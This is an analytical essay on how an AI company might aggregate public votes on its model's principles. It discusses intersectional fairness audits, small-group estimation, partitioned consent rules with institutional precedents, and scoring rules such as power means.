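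### Intersectionality and fairness gerrymandering

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw coined the term intersectionality in 1989. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) summarizes it as the idea that people with several identities can face forms of oppression that people who share only one of those identities do not.

One of Crenshaw's examples was a lawsuit by five Black women against General Motors over layoffs that hit the newest workers first. The company had hired no Black women before 1964. In 1976, a federal court let the women claim discrimination by race or by sex, but not by the two combined. It found no sex discrimination because the company had hired women, all of them white, before 1964.

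Losing a vote about an AI's rules is usually a smaller harm than losing a job, and most votes have a losing side. But as with job losses, checking each group separately can miss what happens to the people who belong to both.

Computer scientists found this problem in classifiers, programs that sort people into classes such as "approve" and "reject". Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named it after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favor one party. They imagine a population that is half Black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women of each race. A classifier approves every Black man and every white woman, and nobody else. It looks fair on race and gender separately because it approves half of each group, but it rejects every Black woman and every white man.

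This can happen without anyone intending it. Kearns and colleagues found similar but less extreme patterns when they applied standard methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2026 review, reports that common techniques for making classifiers fair often succeed on single attributes but fail badly on combinations of them.

### Searching for the people who lost

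Kearns and colleagues' remedy is an audit that searches the possible combinations for the one that a classifier treats worst. They score each group as

share of the population × gap between the group's approval rate and the overall rate.

The same score works for votes. In the example, 69 percent of the 1,000 people vote yes. The members of nation A in camp X score 0.1 × 0.69 = 0.069. Each nation and each camp scores 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, and no other intersection scores more than 0.044, so the audit would correctly identify the members of nation A in camp X. But because the score depends on group size, ten people who all objected would score only about 0.007, and an auditor could easily miss them.

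The search becomes difficult when there are many attributes. Fifty yes-or-no attributes produce more than a quadrillion combinations. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding a badly treated group is as hard as weak agnostic learning, the task of finding a rule that predicts somewhat better than chance when there may be no rule that fits the data perfectly. The tasks are closely related because a simple rule that predicts who votes no also describes a group of people who mostly vote no. Under complexity assumptions standard at the time, no efficient algorithm can find such a group in every case, even when the groups are simple combinations such as "young, rural and religious".

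Later research extended this result to cases that look easier. In *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, Huang and Juba (2026) proved that even approximate auditing is hard when attributes follow bell curves and each group consists of everyone on one side of a flat boundary through the center of the data. Their proof assumes that Learning With Errors, a problem from cryptography, takes nearly exponential time to solve.

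These results are for the worst case, and ordinary methods can still work on real data. For example, Kearns and colleagues used simple regression to audit data on crime in American communities across 18 protected attributes.

The difficulty also disappears when the list of groups is short enough to check one by one. The 2023 study of AI policies used six partitions, with 5 age bands, 2 genders, and 3 groups each for religion, race, education and party. For each partition, a combination either names one group or leaves the partition out, which gives 6 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 4,608 possibilities, including the whole population. A laptop can check all of them almost instantly, so the company's main problem would be finding enough people to ask.

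### Why not give every intersection a veto?

Requiring the consent of each intersection could protect the people in it, but the six partitions have 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 810 complete intersections. Only around 900 people completed each of Konya and colleagues' final votes, an average of little more than one person per intersection.

If each of those 900 people were equally likely to fall in any of the 810 intersections, about 267 intersections would be empty and about 296 would contain exactly one person. The true number of empty intersections is probably higher because some combinations are rare. For example, few Americans aged 18 to 24 have a master's degree.

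Each of the 296 people who were alone in their intersection could then block a policy. Even if 81 percent of them supported it, the share that supported the most popular policy, about 56 would refuse. The company would also have to decide whether an empty intersection counts as consent, which would give it approval from people it never asked, or as refusal, which would block every policy.

A bigger survey would help, but it would be expensive. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited people to judge whether AI-generated images were harmful. They sought 23 to 25 raters for each of 30 intersections of gender, generation and ethnicity, paid each rater $22.50, and based their main results on 637 raters, or about 21 per intersection. Doing the same for 810 intersections would take over 19,000 people and more than $400,000 in pay. Even then, the margin of error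 for an evenly split intersection of 21 people would be about 21 percentage points either way.

Small groups also create a privacy problem. If an intersection has one member, publishing its result reveals that person's vote. If a larger intersection votes unanimously, publishing the result reveals every member's vote. Homan and colleagues, who studied how people rate the safety of chatbot conversations, combined four Middle Eastern or North African raters with three others to keep them anonymous. They estimated that this mixed category was 2.6 times as likely as White raters not to call a conversation safe. Readers can't tell whether that estimate describes the four, the other three or all seven.

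### Estimating what small groups think

Multilevel models are a standard way to draw on other people's answers when a group has few respondents. In a simple version, the estimate for an intersection is

w × (its own result) + (1 − w) × (the prediction from larger groups), with w = n / (n + k).

n is the number of respondents in the intersection, and k is larger when intersections usually resemble the groups around them. If intersections typically differ from the prediction by about 10 points, k is around 21.

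Suppose the prediction for an intersection is 70 percent support, but only 2 of its 10 respondents say yes. Then w is 10/31, and the estimate is 54 percent. If the company used that estimate to decide vetoes, it would record the intersection as consenting even though 8 of the 10 people it asked had refused. With 100 respondents and 20 yes votes, the estimate falls to 29 percent, and the company would record a refusal.

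If an intersection has no respondents, its estimate comes only from the prediction, which can be completely wrong. In the example with nations and camps, adding up the pattern in the other three intersections predicts 80 + 80 − 50 = 110 percent support among nation A's members in camp X, when their true support is zero.

Homan and colleagues used a related model to study 252 raters and 1,340 conversations. Neither race nor gender alone had a clear effect on the ratings, but some combinations did. They estimated that East Asian women were 53.5 percent less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe, whereas South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem. A company that gave separate vetoes to women and to racial groups could miss both patterns.

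The estimates were much less precise for small groups. Among people with no more than a high school education, Indigenous raters were an estimated 3.12 times as likely as White raters to report unsafe content. But the 95 percent interval ran from 0.79 to 15.71, so the data did not rule out that they were less likely to. The whole study had only ten Indigenous raters. Including intersections also hardly improved the overall fit of the model, which explained 60.4 percent of the variation with or without them. But a few intersections may matter a lot to the people in them and still make little difference to predictions about everyone else.

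Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, fitted multilevel models to eight sets of safety ratings. In six of them, adding a rater's cultural zone improved predictions based on age, gender and ethnicity. They estimate that evaluators who ignored culture would label about 10 percent of items safe even though people from some cultural background consider those items unsafe. Yet demographics accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation between raters on average, and culture for about the same. An accurate estimate for a group is therefore a poor guide to what any one member thinks.

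None of the eight studies recruited people by culture and demographics together, so some combinations were bound to include few people. Saakyan and colleagues found that language models did not reliably imitate raters from different backgrounds, so simulated people would be a poor way to fill these gaps. The models were better at identifying items on which cultures would disagree, and a company could use them to decide which amendments need a larger survey.

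### When pooling works

Whether a company should combine data from larger groups depends on how closely people at an intersection resemble those groups. In *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups*, Ling and Ziani (2026) compared combining the data with not combining it, for systems that recommend books and games. G overlapping groups can have up to 2^G intersections, so eight book clubs can produce 256.

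A system that learns the tastes of each intersection separately will eventually serve all of them well, but it cannot use what it learned about one to help another. Ling and Ziani proved an upper bound on how much a group can lose while the system learns. The bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of intersections inside the group, so it is about four times as high for a group with 16 intersections as for a group with one. Actual losses could be much smaller.

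They then ran simulations with up to 200,000 recommendations. For the book site Goodreads, they set each intersection's tastes to the average of its clubs' tastes. Pooling data by club generally worked well there, although one of their two pooling methods did worse when the system recommended five books at a time. For the board game site BoardGameGeek, they used the average ratings from the people in each intersection. Those people's tastes did not have to resemble those of their larger groups, and learning about each intersection separately often did as well as pooling or better.

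Pooling is most accurate when people at an intersection hold views that blend those of their groups, in which case a separate veto would add little. It is least accurate for people like nation A's members in camp X, who most need to be noticed. A company also has far fewer chances to correct its mistakes, because it might change its AI's principles only a few times a year.

### Trigger a review, or name a group

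A company could audit the intersections after each vote and review the proposal if it found strong opposition in one of them. The audit would have to allow for chance, because testing 810 intersections at the usual 5 percent significance level would produce about 40 false alarms on average, even if no intersection differed from the rest.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes counting only the part of a gap that chance can't plausibly explain. Suppose 70 percent of other people support a proposal but only 30 percent of an intersection does, a gap of 40 points. With 100 respondents in the intersection, the margin of error is about 9 points, so 31 points count. With ten respondents, it is about 28 points, so only 12 count. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a "no-power zone" in which a group is too small to support a conclusion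 either way. The company should report such a group's view as unknown, because treating the lack of evidence as consent would hide the people the company knows least about.

*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) describes an audit of how language models treat 10,000 invented people. It tests 738 combinations of attributes and controls the chance of even one false alarm among them. It flags a combination only if the result differs from the sum of the separate attributes' effects. That makes sense for research into how attributes interact, but it would be a mistake in a consent rule. In the earlier example of conflicting pulls, support was 55 percent in both nation B and camp Y, but only 45 percent among people who belonged to both. The audit's test would not flag this group because the two effects simply added up, even though most of its members were overruled.

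The review could follow *CIFA* (2026), a procedure for testing software that analyzes faces. Auditors look for problems that appear only in combinations, developers try to fix them, and the auditors run the same tests again. In a consultation, the company would ask the people at the intersection what they object to, revise the proposal and hold another vote. A false alarm would delay the amendment but not block it. The weakness is that the company could listen to the 100 people in nation A and camp X, change nothing and go ahead.

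If the same intersection kept losing, and its members could show that the results had harmed them, the company could give that intersection a veto without creating hundreds of others. But 50 people could then block any change, compared with 250 when only the nations and camps have vetoes. People also tend to get evidence of harm only after they have lost several times, and a group with money and lawyers will find it easier to collect that evidence.

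### Can groups be divided without end?

Once the members of camp X in nation A have a veto, the women among them could complain that the men outvote them, and then the young women could say the same of the older women. Kearns and colleagues point out that anyone could accuse an imperfect classifier of being unfair to "the people it got wrong". Similarly, any minority that loses a vote can call itself a group.

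One answer is to consider only groups that fairly simple rules can describe using a list of attributes. This includes "religious people under 30" but excludes "everyone who voted no." With enough data, an auditor can tell real patterns in these groups from accidental ones. This restriction stops people from inventing a group after the vote, but somebody still has to write the list. Facebook's hate speech policy, as journalists described it in 2017, protected any combination of listed attributes, so Black women counted as a group in their own right. The list included race, sex and religion but not age.

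A minimum group size is another possible stopping point. Kearns and colleagues allow auditors to ignore very small groups, partly because nobody can estimate much from a handful of people. That is a good reason when the handful is a sample, but if all 12 members of a community vote no, there is no sampling error. The company could still reasonably deny them a veto, since six people could then stop a change for everyone, but it couldn't cite statistical uncertainty as a reason not to hear them.

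A company could also ask whether the people at an intersection share a point of view. Rastogi and colleagues measured this by dividing the agreement within a group by its agreement with outsiders. The ratio was 1.12 for Black raters as a whole, but 1.30 for Black millennials and 1.39 for Black members of Generation Z. For East Asian and Latino members of Generation X it was 0.83, so they agreed with outsiders more than with one another. The researchers tested 31 pairings of two attributes, and only the ratios for the two younger Black groups stayed statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

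By that standard, most intersections would have a weak claim to their own veto, and dividing people further would not automatically create new claims. But these people were judging images, and a group that disagrees about violent pictures might agree on how an AI should discuss its religion. A company would therefore have to repeat the test for the kind of principle it wanted to change.

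## Which rules use several divisions without giving every group a full veto?

A rule that requires everyone's consent favors the existing text, even if nobody consented to it. Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, raised this objection against Calhoun and later theorists of consent. When people disagree about a policy, either keeping or changing it overrides some of them, so Rae concluded that a right of consent for everyone is logically impossible.

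*Adventures in consensus* (Bruenig, 2013) gives the example of an Occupy protest camp where smokers blocked a proposed smoking ban. Nobody had proposed allowing smoking, and other people would have blocked that. The camp had consented to neither policy, so an unstated default applied.

An AI company is in the same position if it lets groups veto amendments to a text it wrote by itself. Making each principle lapse unless the groups renew it would only change the default. Rae mentions the economist Knut Wicksell, who wanted to require unanimity for keeping public spending as well as for increasing it, which makes no spending the default. If an AI model's principle on religion lapsed, the default would be however the model answers questions about religion without it.

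Munger and Vanberg (2021), in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, call the objection serious but reply that its supporters need another test of a text's legitimacy if they reject agreement. If agreement is the only test, though, the company's first text has not passed it. The paper also cites an argument that rules help people predict what others will do, and stop being useful if they change all the time. That is a good reason to make some of an AI's principles hard to change, such as the privacy rules that people rely on when they confide in a model. But a high overall threshold or a long waiting period would also provide stability, so the argument doesn't show which groups should have vetoes.

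By Rae's standard, weakening the vetoes gives up on consent entirely, because even a rule that needs all but one person to agree can overrule somebody, as majority rule and dictatorship can. But a company choosing between imperfect rules still has reason to care how many people each one overrules and how strongly they object.

### Three proposals with equal support

Suppose 1,000 people each belong to a nation, a language community, an age group and an opinion camp. Three proposals each have 60 percent support, but their objectors are in different groups.

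| Group | Members | Yes to R | Yes to S | Yes to T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nation A | 500 | 62% | 72% | 60% |
| Nation B | 500 | 58% | 48% | 60% |
| Majority language | 800 | 70% | 60% | 63% |
| Minority language | 200 | 20% | 60% | 48% |
| Under 40 | 400 | 57% | 60% | 48% |
| 40 and over | 600 | 62% | 60% | 68% |
| Camp X | 500 | 66% | 64% | 72% |
| Camp Y | 500 | 54% | 56% | 48% |

An ordinary majority vote would pass all three proposals, but all three would fail if more than half of every group had to say yes. Rules less strict than that differ in which of the three they would pass.

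| Rule | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of every group, in at least three of the four partitions | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| More than half of each nation, and at least 40% of every other group | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Average of the eight groups' support above 50% | Passes | Passes | Passes |

### Consent in three partitions out of four

If the company needs consent in only three partitions, R passes even though four-fifths of the minority-language speakers oppose it. T fails even though no group is more than 52 percent opposed, because groups in three different partitions refuse consent. The rule can therefore block a proposal that meets mild opposition in several partitions and pass one that meets strong opposition in only one.

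People lose protection under this rule if their group appears in only one partition. If the 200 minority-language speakers also had their own nation, their refusal would count against two partitions, and R would fail. But when they are scattered across nations, which is when they most need a separate veto, the rule lets a company ignore their refusal.

A company could exploit this by deciding in advance which partition to lose. If it wanted to spend less on minority languages, it could ignore the language partition and draft the proposal to please everyone else. It could also add partitions that have little to do with opinions about AI. If the rule requires three partitions out of five, and two of the five are month of birth and handedness, the company needs to win only one of the other three.

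The number of groups also matters, because one refusal loses the whole partition. If each group has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing, all the groups consent 90 percent of the time in a partition of two, but only 36 percent of the time in a partition of 20. A company would often find it easiest to give up the partition with the most groups, which in a worldwide consultation would probably be the division into nations.

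No institution appears to use exactly this rule. The closest example is ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names. Under ICANN's *Bylaws Playbook* (2025), a change to a "fundamental" bylaw needs three-quarters of the board, then approval from three of five community bodies, with no more than one objecting. These bodies represent different interests, including governments, managers of country domains and individual internet users. The rule therefore lets ICANN overrule one group, but not a whole partition. In July 2026, the Empowered Community Administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2026) certified changes to two articles and listed four of the five bodies as approving, all except the governmental committee.

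The limit on objections prevents three bodies from overruling two that object, although a silent body does not count as objecting. A similar limit would help with partitions. For instance, R would fail if the company needed consent in three out of four partitions and also could not proceed when more than two-thirds of any group in the fourth were opposed.

ICANN makes its other bylaws easier to change. An amendment takes effect unless three bodies vote to reject it and no more than one opposes the rejection. Before that vote can happen, one body must file a petition and another must support it. BTW Media's *The empowered community that is not a member* reports that the committee for individual users petitioned against an amendment in June 2026, but the petition failed because no other body supported it.

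The five bodies have not voted down an amendment of either kind since the process began in 2016. This does not count proposals that ICANN dropped before the bodies voted, such as one it abandoned in 2024 after public comments showed little support.

### A full threshold in one partition and a floor in the others

The company could instead require support from more than half of each nation and at least 40 percent of every other group. This rule blocks R, because only 20 percent of the minority-language speakers support it, but passes T, which three groups narrowly oppose.

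Groups outside the favored partition lose protection when they oppose a proposal by a moderate margin. Up to 120 of the 200 minority-language speakers can vote no without stopping it. A proposer needs only the 40 percent of each group who are easiest to persuade, and has no reason to make concessions to the rest.

Whoever chooses the favored partition also has a lot of power. If the camps had the full threshold and the nations had the floor, the results for S and T would be reversed. S would pass because both camps support it and its support in nation B is above 40 percent. T would fail because its support in camp Y is 48 percent.

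The same floor also means that blocking a proposal takes 121 people in the minority-language community and 481 in the majority-language one. Lowering the threshold from more than half to 40 percent adds 21 people to the first figure and 81 to the second.

Several institutions require support from less than a majority of each group, though none applies such a floor to several ways of dividing a whole population. Northern Ireland's 40 percent floor for unionists and nationalists was decisive in 2001, when the rule changes on switching designation passed without a unionist majority. Often the lower floor makes no difference. In the vote on the 2016 Budget Bill described in the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Voting chamber explained*, 67 percent of unionists and 73 percent of nationalists voted yes, so the bill would also have passed if it had needed a majority of each group.

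In Nigeria, a winning presidential candidate needs the most votes nationally and at least a quarter of the votes in two-thirds of the states, according to International IDEA's *Electoral system for the president*. A candidate can therefore win without any support in a third of the states.

This kind of rule needs careful wording because the required fraction may not give a whole number of groups. In 1979, Nigeria had 19 states, and two-thirds of 19 is 12⅔. Shehu Shagari had a quarter of the vote in 12 states and about a fifth in a thirteenth. The electoral authorities declared him the winner, and his rival Obafemi Awolowo challenged the result in court (NigeriaLII, 1979). Awolowo argued that two-thirds meant 13 states, but the Supreme Court ruled for Shagari. A company that required consent from "two-thirds of five partitions" could face the same dispute, since two-thirds of five is 3⅓.

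Voting rules can also create a floor, a minimum level of support from one group, without stating it. FSC's *Rules of Procedure for the General Assembly 2025* (2025) require a motion at the Forest Stewardship Council to win both a majority in each chamber and two-thirds of all votes. The motion in the earlier example, with 55 percent support in every chamber, would therefore fail. The two-thirds requirement also protects the South more than the chamber majorities alone would. North and South have equal weight, so a motion that the whole North supports still needs a third of the southern vote, and one that 80 percent of the North supports needs 53 percent.

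At the 2025 assembly, members voted on 36 motions, and FSC lists 16 that passed. That list does not include a motion to create a fourth chamber for Indigenous members, which would have given them a veto.

ICANN also has a rule in which strong support in one group lowers the requirement for another. In ICANN (2012), a "supermajority" of the council that makes policy for generic domains such as .com means either two-thirds of each of its two houses, or three-quarters of one and a majority of the other. The rule doesn't permanently favor either house, since either can supply the three-quarters.

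### Replacing consent with a score

A company could also combine the groups' support into a single score and require the score to reach a threshold. The next table gives four possible scores for the three proposals.

| Score | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest support in any group | 20% | 48% | 48% |
| Product of all eight | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Geometric mean | 53% | 60% | 58% |
| Average | 56% | 60% | 58% |

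Adding groups affects these scores differently. The lowest score can stay the same or fall. The product falls unless everyone in the new group votes yes. With two groups at 78 percent support, the product is 0.78 × 0.78, or 61 percent. With 19 groups at 78 percent, it is less than 1 percent, even though support within each group is the same. A pass mark of 50 percent for the product would require about 71 percent support in each of two groups, but 96 percent in each of 19. Polis can multiply its groups' estimates safely because it uses the result to rank statements rather than to pass or reject them.

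The geometric mean corrects for the number of groups by taking the nth root of the product of n scores. If 19 groups each have 78 percent support, their geometric mean is also 78 percent, and adding another group lowers it only if that group's support is below the current mean.

*Optimal Voting* (2026) describes a family of scores, called power means, that includes three of the four in the table. Applied to the support a₁, …, aₙ in n groups, the formula is

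((a₁ᵖ + … + aₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

When p is 1, the power mean of the groups' scores is their average. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls toward negative infinity, it approaches the lowest score. A lower p therefore gives more weight to the least satisfied groups.

The difference between the average and the geometric mean is largest when a group is almost unanimous in opposing R. Suppose only 2 of the 200 minority-language speakers supported R, and enough majority-language speakers changed their votes to keep total support at 60 percent. The average would still be 54 percent, but the geometric mean would fall to 37 percent. If nobody in the group supported R, the geometric mean would be zero, so a group can always veto R by opposing it unanimously. This could be a problem with very small groups, since three people might easily agree.

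When a rule averages support across groups, each group's influence shrinks as the number of groups grows. Suppose the average must exceed 50 percent and all groups but one have 60 percent support. If there are two groups, the remaining group can block the proposal if its support is 40 percent or less. If there are four, its support must be 20 percent or less. If there are seven or more, it can't block the proposal even if all its members object.

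An average also gives proposers a reason to favor small groups. If 20 minority-language speakers switch to yes and 20 majority-language speakers switch to no, the total vote stays the same, but the average rises because support goes up 10 points in the smaller group and falls only 2.5 points in the larger one. A company could also raise the score without changing any votes by splitting a group that supports its proposal. Dividing people aged 40 and over into four age bands, each with 68 percent support for T, would raise the average from 58 to 61 percent. Weighting groups by size would prevent both effects, but the average in every partition would then equal overall support, and the rule would be ordinary majority voting.

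Scores that require support from every group also disadvantage groups that want a change nobody else cares about. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) constructs a worst case for ranking comments by "diverse approval", which scores any comment that only one group likes at zero. Suppose a website has 90 users in nine groups of ten and can show ten comments. Each group unanimously likes one comment that appeals to nobody else. Ten other comments appeal only to the same nine people, one from each group. Those ten comments each have 10 percent approval in every group, so the site shows them, and the other 81 users see nothing they like.

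A language community that wanted a model to handle its dialect better could have the same problem if other people were indifferent. Such a score would protect the community from unwelcome changes, but would also make it harder to fix a text that had served the community badly from the start, which was Rae's concern.

### Adjusting how much the unhappiest group counts

In their 2023 study of AI policies, Konya and colleagues ranked answers by the lowest support in any group, but they thought this too narrow because it ignores the size of groups and depends entirely on the least agreeable one. They proposed a weighted average that a company could adjust:

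score = (w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ), with wⱼ = e^(α(b − aⱼ)) × sⱼ^β.

Here aⱼ is the support in group j, sⱼ is its share of the population, and b is the lowest support in any group. A higher α gives more weight to groups with low support, and a higher β gives more weight to large groups.

Suppose three groups make up 60, 30 and 10 percent of the population, and their support is 80, 60 and 30 percent.

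| α | β | Score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 69% | Overall support |
| 0 | 1/2 | 64% | Average weighted by the square root of group size |
| 0 | 0 | 57% | Simple average of the groups |
| 5 | 1/2 | 44% | Leans toward the least supportive groups, with some weight for size |
| 5 | 0 | 38% | Leans toward the least supportive groups, ignoring size |
| Very large | Any | 30% | Lowest support in any group |

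For example, when α is 5 and β is 0, the three weights are about 0.08, 0.22 and 1. The smallest group gets about 12 times the weight of the largest, although it has a sixth as many members.

With a threshold of half, the proposal passes under the first three settings and fails under the others. The smallest group is protected only if α is high enough, so a company that set α after seeing the votes could decide the result. Even when α is fixed, its effect depends on the scale used for support. If somebody entered support as 80 instead of 0.8, an α of 5 would make the score almost identical to the lowest group's support.

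A more serious flaw in the formula is that more support can lower the score. Raising a group's support also reduces its weight, which can more than cancel the gain. In the example with α at 5 and β at 0, the score is 38.3 percent. If support in the largest group fell from 80 to 60 percent, the score would rise to 39.3 percent. Added support lowers the score whenever a group's support is already more than 1/α above the score, which here means 20 percentage points. A proposer could therefore improve a score by making a proposal worse for its strongest supporters. Power means avoid this problem, because extra support in one group never lowers them.

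The adjustable formula exists only on paper, and Konya and colleagues considered the right choice of measure an open question.

Averages, geometric means and minimums have had some use in AI training, where the resulting score affects how a model learns to behave. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes earlier research that trained a model to serve several parties, using each of these measures as the objective. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that some work on such explicit ways of combining preferences is not yet settled practice. No AI company is known to have used such a score to decide whether an amendment to its model's principles passes.
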